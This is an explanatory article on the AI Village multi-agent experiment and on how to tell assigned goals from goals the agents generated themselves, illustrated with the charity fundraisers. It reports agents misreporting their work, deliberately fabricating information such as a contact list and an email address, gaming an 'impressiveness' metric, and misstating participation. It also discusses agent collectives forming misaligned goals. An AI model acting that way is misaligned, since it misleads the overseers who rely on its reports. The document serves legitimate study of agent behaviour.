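# Assigned and self-generated goals in the AI Village experiments

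## What the AI Village is and what its records show

The AI Village is a public experiment in which language models from competing companies each use their own computer and write to one another in a group chat. Sage, a non-profit organisation, has run it since April 2025 through AI Digest, its project for explaining AI to the public. Each model runs as an agent, meaning that it runs in a loop with tools and a file of notes and can act over many steps. Staff usually set the agents a goal, such as raising money for charity, but in some weeks tell them to choose their own. Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, told the Hindustan Times (*Bot on earth?*) that the Village should help people understand what such systems can do and what they "choose to do in open-ended settings".

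The question is whether several agents that share a task can, as a group, start pursuing a goal that nobody asked for. This matters to a dispute about catastrophic risk from AI because many of the best-known arguments depend on there being a single system that pursues one goal strongly and consistently. If a group can adopt a goal that none of its members held alone, the absence of such a system would be less reassuring. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that new ways of communicating help agents form an ad hoc collective and may make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals of their own.

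### From the proposal to 27 agents

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, recalls in *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025) that he pitched the idea to Sage in August 2024. According to the staff's *Season recap of the village* (2025), he proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal in its own way, and streaming the whole process to the public. Staff tried the format with four agents and one shared goal.

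The change from separate goals to a shared one affects what the experiment can show. Kokotajlo hoped to learn, among other things, whether AI systems with different long-term goals would develop similar subgoals, comparable to human drives for money, status or power. (A subgoal is a step an agent takes because it seems to serve a goal it already has.) Such similarities would stand out among 100 agents with 100 different goals, since their instructions wouldn't explain them. Four agents with the same instruction can be expected to work toward the same end, so evidence that the group had a goal of its own has to come from something other than that shared effort.

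The first four models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. *Introducing the AI Village* (Binksmith, 2025) announced the project a week after it began. Each agent had a computer, they shared a group chat, and their goal was to raise as much money for charity as possible. Staff started replacing models almost at once. According to AI Digest's timeline of the Village, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o on 15 April, o3 replaced o1 on 16 April, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April. When the first goal ended in May, with about $2,000 raised, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only original model left. "The group" in these records therefore refers to a changing set of models, whose membership sometimes changes in the middle of a goal.

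Later, staff mostly added models and removed few. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026), a review of the first nine months on the AI Village blog, staff member Shoshannah Tekofsky writes that they retire an agent either because it cannot use the software, as with xAI's Grok 4, or because it keeps derailing the others, as with o3, which spread invented information for months. A retired agent can return with its memory intact.

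Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer, gives the latest figures in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026), an article in the magazine *Asterisk*. She counts 27 agents, running eight hours a day. The figure for June 2026 comes from Binksmith's answers to frequently asked questions in *How the AI Village works* (2026).

| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Source |
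|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | Tekofsky |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | Tekofsky |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | Tekofsky |
| June 2026 | over 15 | 4 | Binksmith |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | Kozobarich |

If every agent runs for the whole session, the Village has grown from 8 agent-hours a day to 216. Findings from spring 2025 describe a small group of weak models that visitors often interrupted, so they may be weak evidence about the larger and more capable group of 2026.

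### How an agent acts and remembers

Binksmith describes a simple loop that drives each agent. The Village's server sends the model a prompt containing basic staff-written information about the agent's situation and tools, a reminder of the current goal, the agent's memory file, the recent chat, and the agent's latest actions and reasoning. The model picks a tool from a menu, for instance to click at certain coordinates, type text or post a message. The server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot, and sends a new prompt that includes the screenshot.

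A model can take in only so much text at once, so after every 40 actions the software prompts the agent to write down anything worth keeping. The note goes at the end of the agent's memory file, and the agent starts a new session with the updated file. When the file grows too long, the agent has to condense it. The file carries over when the agent's goal changes. An agent that enters a free week, when staff tell it to choose what to do, therefore starts with notes from all its earlier assignments, and a project that looks spontaneous may have come from one of them.

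Kozobarich observed that when the notes are condensed, conclusions tend to remain while the doubts attached to them disappear. An agent can then act on "I checked the document" as fact when the check was partial or never happened, and other agents can build on the claim.

The agents do not all work under the same conditions. Gemini models get a few extra instructions to prevent recurring mistakes, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images, uses only typed commands. By June 2026, staff usually split the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest. Agents in separate rooms see different conversations, which is a reason not to treat them all as one group without checking what each could read.

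### Who can influence the agents

Staff open each goal with a kickoff message in the chat and repeat the goal in every agent's prompt. The kickoff message can also include other suggestions. On 2 April 2026, when staff opened AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), they also suggested that the agents write to memory that the previous goal, "Pick your own goal!", was done. If an agent dropped a self-chosen project that week, this suggestion is an obvious possible reason.

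After the kickoff, staff send steering messages to correct or redirect the agents. Binksmith estimates "maybe 1-4" of these in a typical week. Staff write when they have to pause the Village for a technical fault, or when the agents are understandably confused about the software. They sometimes also step in when agents "massively diverge" from the goal, but often they hold back to see how far the agents will go. A long detour that staff left alone is better evidence about the agents than one they interrupted, because nobody can know how long the interrupted detour would have lasted.

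Binksmith gave his estimate when the agents ran for 20 hours a week. A later copy of his answers, on the AI Village newsletter's site, includes the new eight-hour day but still has the old sentence about 20 hours and one to four messages, so it is unclear how often staff write now that the agents' weekly hours have doubled.

In the first months, any visitor to the website could also write in the chat. Some visitors helped agents that were stuck, some sent them on errands, and some made fun of them. In the summer of 2025, staff asked each agent to set up a merchandise store and said the most profitable store would win. Visitors announced that squirrel products were crashing and Japanese bears were rising. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped its planned design of a neural network blooming like a flower and made a bear T-shirt. Staff then restricted the chat to agents to see what strategies they would adopt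 without human advice, according to an editor's note in AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* (2025).

When the contest ended on 16 July, staff gave the agents a few free days and reopened the chat. They told the agents they did not need to follow visitors' suggestions; the full message is on the page for AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025). Binksmith dates the end of the open chat to August 2025, but Tekofsky describes all of July to September as a period with no humans in the chat. Because these accounts differ, one has to check the chat log to determine whether a visitor proposed anything the agents took up in those weeks.

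The agents are still open to outside influence because they browse the web and receive email, and Binksmith says only that their strategies since the closure are "probably" their own invention. Staff also control much of what the agents can do in public. Before an agent contacts a person or posts on a website meant for people, it must submit the recipient and the text for approval, and staff approve messages that they expect to give the recipient substantial value. Replies to people who wrote first and messages to AI systems outside the Village need no approval. An agent that keeps to its own documents and websites under this rule may do so because that is the easiest option allowed, rather than because it prefers documents to people.

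### What each kind of record is worth

In June 2026, Binksmith announced the release of the Village's data on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* (2026) contains about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million turns of computer use, most of them with a screenshot. Researchers have to apply for access. AI Digest updates the files roughly once a week.

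The chat log is the best evidence of who proposed what, and when. It records the room and time of every message from agents and humans. It is much weaker evidence of what actually happened, because agents misreport their own work. AI Digest advises researchers to treat an agent's account as a claim and check it against the screenshots. In the merchandise contest, for example, Gemini blamed software bugs for its troubles and wrote that it was racing to list its T-shirt with a day to go. According to the editor's notes, most of the bugs were Gemini's own misclicks, and it had uploaded the shirt with five days to spare.

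The timeline summaries are even less reliable. A Claude model writes them, and AI Digest marks each one as possibly inaccurate. The model doesn't see inside the computer sessions, so it relies heavily on what the agents wrote in the chat. The order counts in the summary of AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* (2025) differ sharply from those staff found at the end of the contest, when they checked the agents' accounts at Printful, which printed the goods.

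| Agent | Orders, by the staff's check | Orders, by the Claude-written summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | none; "never successfully listed a single product" |

The timeline's errors repeat the agents' own mistakes. Opus had misread its dashboard and overcounted, and o3 believed it had no orders. Because the timeline can repeat a group's account of itself, it should be treated with caution as evidence of whether the group changed its aim. It is still useful for dates, the wording of goals and the kickoff messages, which staff reproduce in full.

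Memory files are good evidence of what an agent carried from one day to the next, but not of whether it was true. Kozobarich describes a game in which the agents had to find a saboteur among themselves. They voted out an agent after it had a technical failure. Staff explained the next day that the failure had been real, yet one agent's memory recorded the incident as a false claim of platform problems. Such errors are still somewhat useful for studying a group's own goals, since an agent acts on the version in its file. If the same unassigned goal appeared in several agents' files and stayed there for weeks, that would be stronger evidence of a group goal than an enthusiastic exchange in the chat.

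The agents' written reasoning is another source, though it also has limits. Tekofsky reports that staff searched 109,000 summaries of reasoning for deliberate deception. They found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. They also found self-serving falsehoods with no such intention in the reasoning. Someone reading the reasoning could likewise miss an aim that no agent states.

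Staff blog posts are more careful than the automatic summaries, and their writers can check what happened in the accounts and on the screens, but the posts are also selective. For their writing on the first 30 days, staff automatically summarised 60 hours of footage on five channels and drew their general observations from the summaries. Binksmith says that the agents now produce so much that staff miss much of it. There is also little independent commentary to compare with the staff's accounts. Of the twelve posts on the AI Village (2026) newsletter up to early July 2026, Tekofsky and Binksmith wrote eleven, and Kozobarich wrote the other as a guest.

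Outsiders can check much of this in the dataset. It includes a table of goals for individual agents, which appear in an agent's prompt below the shared goal and may explain conduct that looks unprompted in the chat. It also includes a dated list of changes to the scaffold, the software that supplies the models with their prompts, tools and memory. A single change to the scaffold may explain a sudden change in behaviour across all the agents. AI Digest has left out the exact prompts that each model received, but may release them separately to researchers it has vetted. Without them, outsiders can reconstruct most of what an agent was told, but cannot be certain of all of it.

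### One run, and one copy of each model

Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". An existence proof shows that a behaviour can occur, but not how often or why. In a reply to a reader of the season recap, a staff member explained that the team wanted to present current capabilities in an accessible way, so it was doing "a single canonical village run" instead of a series of experiments. If the same four models had started again in April 2025, they might have picked another charity, divided the work differently or got stuck at a different point.

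The single run also makes it hard to tell a model's habits from the history of one copy of it. Each model normally has one instance in the Village, with one memory. During the merchandise contest Gemini 2.5 Pro kept noting interface errors in its file, and came to expect that the next misclick would be a bug too. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same pattern, and the records cannot answer her. A group adds to the difficulty, because the agents influence one another: o3 once invented a contact list of 93 people, every other agent accepted it, and the Village lost more than eight hours. (Staff have tried some of the goals with one agent working alone, and report that it typically did about as well as the whole Village.)

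The Village has made one partial exception to its rule of running a single copy of each model. Staff added a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold to test whether the Village's own software held the models back. Over four months, Binksmith and his colleagues noticed no major difference in competence between the two. The second copy joined a Village that was already running, so the comparison gives little evidence of what a whole group would do if it started afresh.

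## How to tell an assigned goal from one the agents generated

Even with a single run, a reader of the log can rule out the ordinary explanations of what the agents did, beginning with the ones that are easiest to check. That takes four steps:

1. Read the kickoff message and every steering message, and list what staff asked for, what they suggested and what they forbade.
2. Class the activity as the assigned goal, a subgoal of it, a choice that staff invited, or a departure that nobody invited.
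3. Find out whether one agent or several held the end.
4. Test three rival explanations: the instructions, the habits of individual models, and a process in the group.

The procedure distinguishes self-generated goals from group-level goals, which are easy to confuse. A self-generated goal is one that no person named and that the agents adopted themselves, and a single agent can have one. A group-level goal explains the agents' joint behaviour better than their separate instructions and habits do, and the agents adjust their behaviour to keep pursuing it when something blocks them.

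### What staff asked, suggested and forbade

A message can steer the agents considerably even when it sets no goal. In the kickoff message for AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), sent on 6 October 2025, staff asked each agent to choose a goal for the week and state it at the start of each day. Agents could work alone or share a goal with another agent, but staff suggested that they shouldn't all pick the same one. Staff also barred the agents from creating documents or spreadsheets and from reporting supposed bugs, which staff said were the agents' own mistakes.

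According to the timeline's summary, the agents then pursued different projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made generative art, o3 worked on a bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, and GPT-5 archived research papers. Staff had suggested this, and agents that never read one another's replies might have spread out just as widely, so the variety doesn't show that the agents divided the work as a group.

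A ban is useful in a different way, because a kickoff message that forbids an activity can't be the reason agents do it. In the middle of that week, according to the same summary, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote an AI governance framework and a retrospective of the Village, even though the kickoff message had banned documents. Habit is the more likely cause, since staff remarked in that message that the agents had been making a lot of documents lately.

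The timing of steering messages matters. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), the agents spent part of the free week of December 2025 documenting supposed computer bugs, until a staff member reminded them that most of the problems were their own errors. They then built dashboards and a protocol for managing memory. Someone who started reading after the reminder might think the agents had turned to useful work on their own.

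The list should also note what kind of goal staff had set. Binksmith distinguishes collaborative goals, such as organising an event, from parallel ones, where each agent builds its own project, and competitive ones, such as a chess tournament. Agents told to collaborate will look like a group anyway, so joint work is better evidence of a self-generated goal when staff had told them to compete.

Tracing a goal's origin requires checking earlier messages as well as those from the week in question, because an agent can recover an old assignment after dropping it from its notes. Besides their memory files, the agents have a search tool that lets them ask about a range of dates, and another AI model answers from the full chat transcript.

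### Subgoals, invitations and departures

A subgoal makes sense only as long as it serves the goal. Agents that open a social media account to raise money haven't acquired a separate desire for followers. But if they keep seeking followers after the fundraiser has closed, without a new instruction that covers it, something other than the fundraising goal must explain their behavior.

In a free week, staff ask for a goal and the agents have to name one, so the instruction explains why they have a goal but not why they chose that particular one. A joint project from such a week, such as the Village Event Log, therefore starts as an invited choice. It is weaker evidence of a tendency to form goals than an uninvited departure from an assigned goal would be.

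An agent departs from its assigned goal only when it pursues a different one. An agent that waits for the others, or spends a day on a failed login, has only stalled, and one that does the assigned work badly is still pursuing the assigned goal. In June 2026, during AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026), agents in the room for less capable models ran millions of arithmetic loops to push up an "impressiveness" metric, until staff stepped in. If staff had set the metric, the agents were pursuing an assigned goal badly. The loops would count as a departure only if the agents had made up the metric themselves.

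*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated society of tens of thousands of agents, where an agent's long-term objective can come from the platform's initial settings, the agent's own reflection or human steering. The platform stores the objective in the agent's long-term memory in all three cases. A goal's presence in a Village memory file likewise doesn't show where the goal came from, so one has to trace it back to the first message or note that mentions it. That search will sometimes end at a message from another agent, which *AIvilization v0* doesn't list as a separate origin.

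### One agent's project or several agents' end

Agents can cooperate on something that only one of them wants. In the October free week, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to fit the agents' personality-test scores into a chart template. GPT-5 wrote three versions of the template, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent scores from the wrong test. Although three agents contributed, GPT-5 may have been answering requests for help while its own goal remained the archive of papers.

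To find out who held a goal, a reader can check who proposed it, who changed their plans because of it, and whose memory files still contain it some days later. If the project stopped when the proposer lost interest, the other agents were probably just helping.

Several agents can also have the same goal individually without having it as a group. Every agent in a chess tournament may want to win, but winning isn't the group's goal. Agents in separate chat rooms may even adopt identical projects because they are similar models reading similar prompts.

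### Instructions, habits or a process in the group

If instructions explain the behaviour, it should begin when the agents receive them and change when the instructions change, and a single agent with the same prompt should behave in much the same way. If a model's habits explain the behaviour, the model should do the same thing in other weeks and without other agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5's six artworks in October, for instance, needed no contribution from another agent.

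It is harder to show that a behaviour comes from a process in the group. If it does, it should weaken or disappear when the agents can't read what the others write. Even then, the process need not have an aim. The other agents' trust in o3 helped its invented list of contacts spread through the Village, but it would be strange to conclude that the group wanted a false list.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) addresses the general form of the remaining problem, which is deciding when several language models with separate instructions and aims behave like one agent with a coherent goal. Philosophers offer at least three standards for this, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same week in the Village.

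Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups meet the requirements for being an agent. According to the summary of their 2011 book in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), an agent must have beliefs (states that represent how things are), desires or preferences that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. Their examples of group agents include companies, trade unions, governments and universities.

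A voting paradox shows why a group's beliefs can't just be whatever most members believe. Suppose three agents agree to back a charity only if it is effective and easy to donate to online. Agent A thinks both are true, B thinks only that the charity is effective, and C thinks only that donating is easy. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also votes against backing the charity, so the group would contradict itself if it adopted the majority's view on all three points. It could instead vote on the two conditions and accept what follows. It would then back a charity that two of its three members would have rejected, so the decision would belong to the group in a way that the result of a direct vote on the charity would not.

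To meet this standard, a chat log would have to show something lasting, such as a shared plan or a voting rule, that held the group's view of the facts and its aim. The agents would have to act on that view and aim even when they would have chosen differently, and update them when the facts changed. The standard doesn't depend on whether anything in the group is conscious. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) considers group agents and AI systems together, and treats the moral status that conscious AI systems might have as very hypothetical.

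**Bratman.** The philosopher Michael Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared intention out of the plans of individuals. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if five things hold:

- each intends that they travel there together;
- each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which excludes locking the other in the boot of the car;
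- each intends that their detailed plans fit together, and that they respond to each other along the way;
- each will keep the intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does;
- all this is open enough that each can know it from the evidence.

People who avoid colliding on a crowded pavement respond to one another, but they are not walking together in this sense. In a log, the evidence would be messages and notes in which several agents intend a joint result, change their plans to fit, and help an agent that gets stuck. The agents needn't have the same reasons. Bratman also allows much of the content to be tacit, so they don't have to state every condition in the chat.

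Clashing plans don't by themselves rule out a shared intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out that Bratman doesn't explicitly require the detailed plans to mesh in fact. The test is whether the agents try to repair the clash when they notice it. The older version of the openness condition, on the website Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, requires common knowledge, whereas the 2022 version requires only that each participant can find out the relevant facts. The weaker condition is easier to meet in the Village because an agent can look up an old message that is no longer in its notes.

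Bratman presents his five conditions as sufficient but leaves open whether acting together requires them. A log that meets the conditions is therefore evidence of a shared intention, but agents may still share one when their log doesn't meet them.

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that something has beliefs and desires in the full sense if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range. Taking this stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. On his view, one needn't find the beliefs and desires inside it first.

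Dennett himself raises the objection that one can treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and it will behave exactly as predicted. But everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, so the desire adds no predictive power. The claim that the group wanted to write documents has the same defect if one arrives at it by counting the documents. To test such a claim, a reader can form it from the first days of a project and check whether it predicts the later days better than the prompts and the models' known habits do.

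Another of his examples suggests checking whether other agents would have done the same thing. He imagines Martians who can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order, but who miss a real pattern because they don't notice that many other movements, by many other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, if any of four agents would have repaired a shared website, a description of the group captures a pattern that is missing from the history of the agent that happened to repair it.

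Dennett also argues that having to put a desire into words often makes it more specific, and that the speaker then has an interest in satisfying exactly what he declared. In October, staff asked the agents to state their goals every morning, so a precise goal in the chat may be partly a product of that request. Once an agent copies the goal into its memory file, the goal can shape what the agent does next.

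Three invented cases show how the standards come apart.

| Case | List and Pettit | Bratman | Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents adopt a plan under a voting rule; the outvoted agents do their parts but don't care about the result | Strong candidate, if the plan guides later decisions | The outvoted agents don't meet his conditions | Yes, if the plan predicts more than the prompts do |
| Each agent wants the group to finish a website and fits its work to the others'; there is no vote or common plan | Doubtful, because the group has no settled view of its own | Strong candidate | Yes, if the aim predicts what they do when plans fail |
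| No agent mentions a joint aim, but whenever one stops maintaining a page, another takes over | Depends on whether the page works as the group's record and guide | Possible, if the agents have the intentions tacitly | Strong candidate |

Prediction is the most practical place to start when reading the Village's log, because it relies least on what the agents write about themselves. It is also the easiest standard to abuse. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. He later insisted that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He also accepted that two rival interpretations may predict about equally well. In that case, the log might never give a reader grounds to choose between them.

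### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They take a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a value, and calculate how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues high values than by guessing at random. In slightly simplified notation, their measure is:

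G(π, U) = max over m in M(U) of E [ Σ ( log m(d | x) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour and U is the utility function. M(U) is a set of models of how something pursuing U might behave. For every average value of U the system could achieve, the set contains the most random behaviour that achieves it, so it covers clumsy pursuit as well as perfect pursuit. m(d | x) is the probability a model gives to choice d when the system has information x, and 1/n is the probability of d under random guessing among n options. The formula adds up the differences over all the choices, averages over the system's actual behaviour (the E), and keeps the model that predicts best.

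Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also assigns 80 per cent to moving towards the cheese, and its average log-probability (using natural logarithms) is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function.

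If nobody knows which goal to test, one can search a class of utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both this search and the test for a known goal in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they made the agent's moves more random, the scores fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge, perfect behaviour scored lower for the true goal, because an easier goal can be reached by accident in more ways. A vague aim such as "make something useful" has the same problem in the Village. The agents could satisfy it in so many ways that success is little evidence that they were aiming at it.

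Computing the measure requires running other behaviours in the same environment, so recordings of the Village are not enough. Nobody can put a different set of agents in front of the same donors in April 2025. The result also depends on which outcomes one chooses to measure, so a low score may mean only that one measured the wrong outcome. With a flexible enough class of utility functions, any deterministic behaviour gets the maximum score relative to its own actions, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model against the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. The target has to be something outside the chat, such as donations received or people attending an event.

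The measure also can't replace the first two steps, because it doesn't show who chose the goal. An agent that obeys every instruction may look aimless over several months unless the calculation includes those instructions, but if it does, a high score may reflect only obedience.

Subgoals cause a related difficulty. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. If agents can raise donations only by bringing visitors to a page, they will look at least as interested in visitors as in donations. Separating the two requires a change in circumstances, such as a week in which more visitors would no longer bring in money. The researchers accept that their measure describes behaviour under the observed conditions, and they leave distinguishing true from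 spurious goals under new conditions to future work.

Group size also complicates comparisons. The maximum score grows with the number of choices, so 27 agents could score higher than four without being any more single-minded.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical problems with the definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations, including those with many interacting agents. Dennett's distinction answers part of this, because once two people have agreed on the outcomes, the candidate goals and the rival predictors, they can check which predictor is most accurate. They still have to make those choices themselves, but a reader of the log can at least make them before looking at the days he wants to predict.

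### Two agents and two tasks

An invented example shows how much we can learn from a calculation on two agents' records. In each round, agents A and B each pick task 1 or task 2. Each agent picks each task half the time, but the two pick different tasks in 90 per cent of rounds.

| | B picks task 1 | B picks task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A picks task 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| A picks task 2 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

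Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, with one bit for a fair coin toss. Each agent's own record looks like a series of coin tosses, so if the choices were independent, the pair would carry 2 bits of uncertainty. The real figure is lower:

−(2 × 0.45 × log₂ 0.45 + 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 1.04 + 0.43 = 1.47 bits

The difference of about 0.53 bits is the information gained from knowing how the choices pair up, and it can't be found in either agent's record alone. Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) applies information measures to whole groups of agents to look for synergy between them.

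Over enough rounds, a result like this would establish that the choices are coordinated, but not that the agents have a goal. The figure doesn't depend on what the coordination achieves, since two agents that picked the *same* task in 90 per cent of rounds would also give 0.53 bits. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues doesn't establish a goal either. If the pair is treated as a single system whose aim is to get both tasks done, the score is again 0.53 bits, in base-2 logarithms. The aim "avoid doing the same task" gets the same score, because with two agents and two tasks the two aims always succeed and fail together.

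The pattern could have several causes. Staff might have told the agents not to duplicate work, as they suggested in October. A timetable in the software might usually send A and B to different tasks. B might habitually take whatever A has left. Or both agents might have the goal of getting both tasks finished.

Blocking task 1 would be more informative, because these causes would then lead to different behaviour. Agents on a timetable would keep going to task 1 when their turn came. Agents that only wanted to avoid duplication could leave one agent idle or send it to an unrelated third task. Agents that wanted both tasks finished would probably look for another way to get the result of task 1 or ask staff to restore access, and one of them might give up its own work to help.

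Even that last response is ambiguous, since A and B might each be trying to get both tasks done without sharing the goal. To test this, one could block task 1 for A only and see whether B takes it over and whether A picks up what B has left. One could also run B alone with the same prompt. If B works just as hard to complete both tasks without A, its own instructions and habits are enough to explain its behavior.

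## The charity fundraisers of 2025 and 2026

The Village's first goal is a useful case for this procedure because staff set it twice, a year apart, in the same words: "Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it". The agents could decide which charity to support and how to raise the money. Choosing the charity was therefore an invited choice, and setting up a donation page or a Twitter account was a subgoal.

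Staff gave the agents more guidance in 2026 than in 2025. In the kickoff message, which AI Digest reproduces in full, Binksmith reminded the agents that they were a team, recommended a "widely known and recognizable" charity, and told them that the Village had pursued the same goal a year earlier. The agents' choice of a famous charity in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of their own preferences than their choice in 2025.

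### The first run

On their first day, the four agents chose Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to children. Binksmith describes them searching the web and writing documents, with o1 building a spreadsheet to compare charities. According to AI Digest's summary, they relied on figures from GiveWell, which estimates how much good a donation does, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited a cost of $3,500 per life saved.

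Staff had not set a fundraising target, and the agents took their first one from that estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up the JustGiving page *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International*, which had a target of $3,500. The page described this amount as enough to potentially save one child's life.

The agents later added a second charity, Malaria Consortium. The JustGiving page *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* explains that supporters in the European Union couldn't give to the first campaign because of restrictions on cross-border donations. Staff had asked for one charity, so on a strict reading the agents exceeded their instructions. But the second page let people donate who otherwise couldn't, and the agents put its cost per life saved at about the same $3,500. The agents found another way to pursue the assigned goal when it was blocked, which is good evidence that the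 goal was guiding their actions, but not that they had acquired a new one.

The agents publicized the fundraiser mostly on Twitter. According to AI Digest, their best-received posts came from a parody in which executives of a mosquito company panicked about donations to malaria prevention. The agents also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Their closing post there, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, reported that as of 9 May 2025 they had raised $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine supporters for Malaria Consortium. The total of $1,984 was 28 per cent of their target, which by then was $7,000.

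Sources give slightly different figures for this run. JustGiving's page for Malaria Consortium shows $502.26, so the agents appear to have rounded up. The timeline gives the length as 38 days, while AI Village's *Season 1 Recap*, the newsletter version of the staff's recap, gives it as 30 days of about two hours each. According to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026), the agents later worked out that the timeline counts every calendar day, including weekends, with 2 April 2025 as Day 1. Day 38 is therefore 9 May, the date of the closing post. That period contains 28 weekdays, so "30 days" is probably a rounded count of the days on which the Village ran.

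The AI Digest timeline also lists 66 "agent hours" for the fundraiser. Four agents working two hours a day would have exceeded that total in under two weeks, so it must count the hours the Village was running, regardless of how many agents took part.

### How much depended on one agent and on visitors

The total is for the whole group, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much of the work that could bring in money. It created the first donation page and the Twitter account, wrote most of the tweets, hosted a public question-and-answer session, sent out a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. AI Village staff call it "unambiguously our top performer". Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to set up the same donation page in parallel and failed. The agents had split the social media platforms among themselves, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept a working campaign going.

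This makes the $1,984 poor evidence of collective effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its own instruction to raise money, might have raised a similar sum alone. Another agent might also have taken over its work if it had been missing, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already attempting some of the same tasks. Only a second run without Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have distinguished these possibilities.

Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment* put the first week's total at $257 and reported that most donations came from people watching the experiment. Binksmith's announcement, at about the same time, gave $300. The agents didn't have to find the viewers who donated, because they were already on the website and could talk to the agents in the chat.

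Visitors helped in other ways. One suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet use ChatGPT to make a profile picture, and it did. When the same agent wrote a thank-you email to donors and made up the address, a person had to tell it that the address wasn't real and that debugging wouldn't fix the problem.

Visitors also drew the agents away from fundraising. On the first day, one asked o1 to play Wordle, a word-guessing game, and it agreed. Others got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to build an arcade game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch cat videos and Gemini 2.5 Pro to teach mathematics in Spanish. Staff had not invited these departures from the assigned goal, but they don't count as self-generated goals because a person had suggested each one. They mainly show how easily a chat message could displace the goal in an agent's prompt.

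### The second run

On 2 April 2026, staff gave the goal to four agents: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Staff kept the number at four to make the runs more comparable. The other agents were in a separate room with the goal "Pick your own goal!", as staff confirmed in the closing message in AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026).

The agents' own posts are not a reliable record of who took part. In *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) introduced itself as one of 12 agents running the campaign. In a post announcing the campaign, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) listed DeepSeek among the collaborating models, although it was in the other room. A reader who relied on these posts would attribute the goal to several agents that didn't have it.

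This time the agents chose Doctors Without Borders (MSF), a medical charity that works in conflicts and epidemics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told readers that the agents had "collectively identified" the cause as high-impact, and appealed to analysis in the style of effective altruism. Unlike the agents in 2025, it gave no estimate of cost per life. It also did not mention that staff had recommended a well-known charity, which is a simpler explanation for the choice.

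Claude Opus 4.6 opened a page on the donation site Every.org, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), with a target of $5,000. In updates on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) reported $65 from two donors on Day 367, the second day of the campaign, and $115 from three donors on Day 371.

For the first 12 days, the agents were also wrong about the record they were trying to beat. They had seen $232 on a page from the previous year and taken it for the full total. By Day 378 they had raised $300 and were celebrating what they thought was a new record. Binksmith then told them that the real figure was $1,984, and one agent wrote in the chat that they needed more than $2,000.

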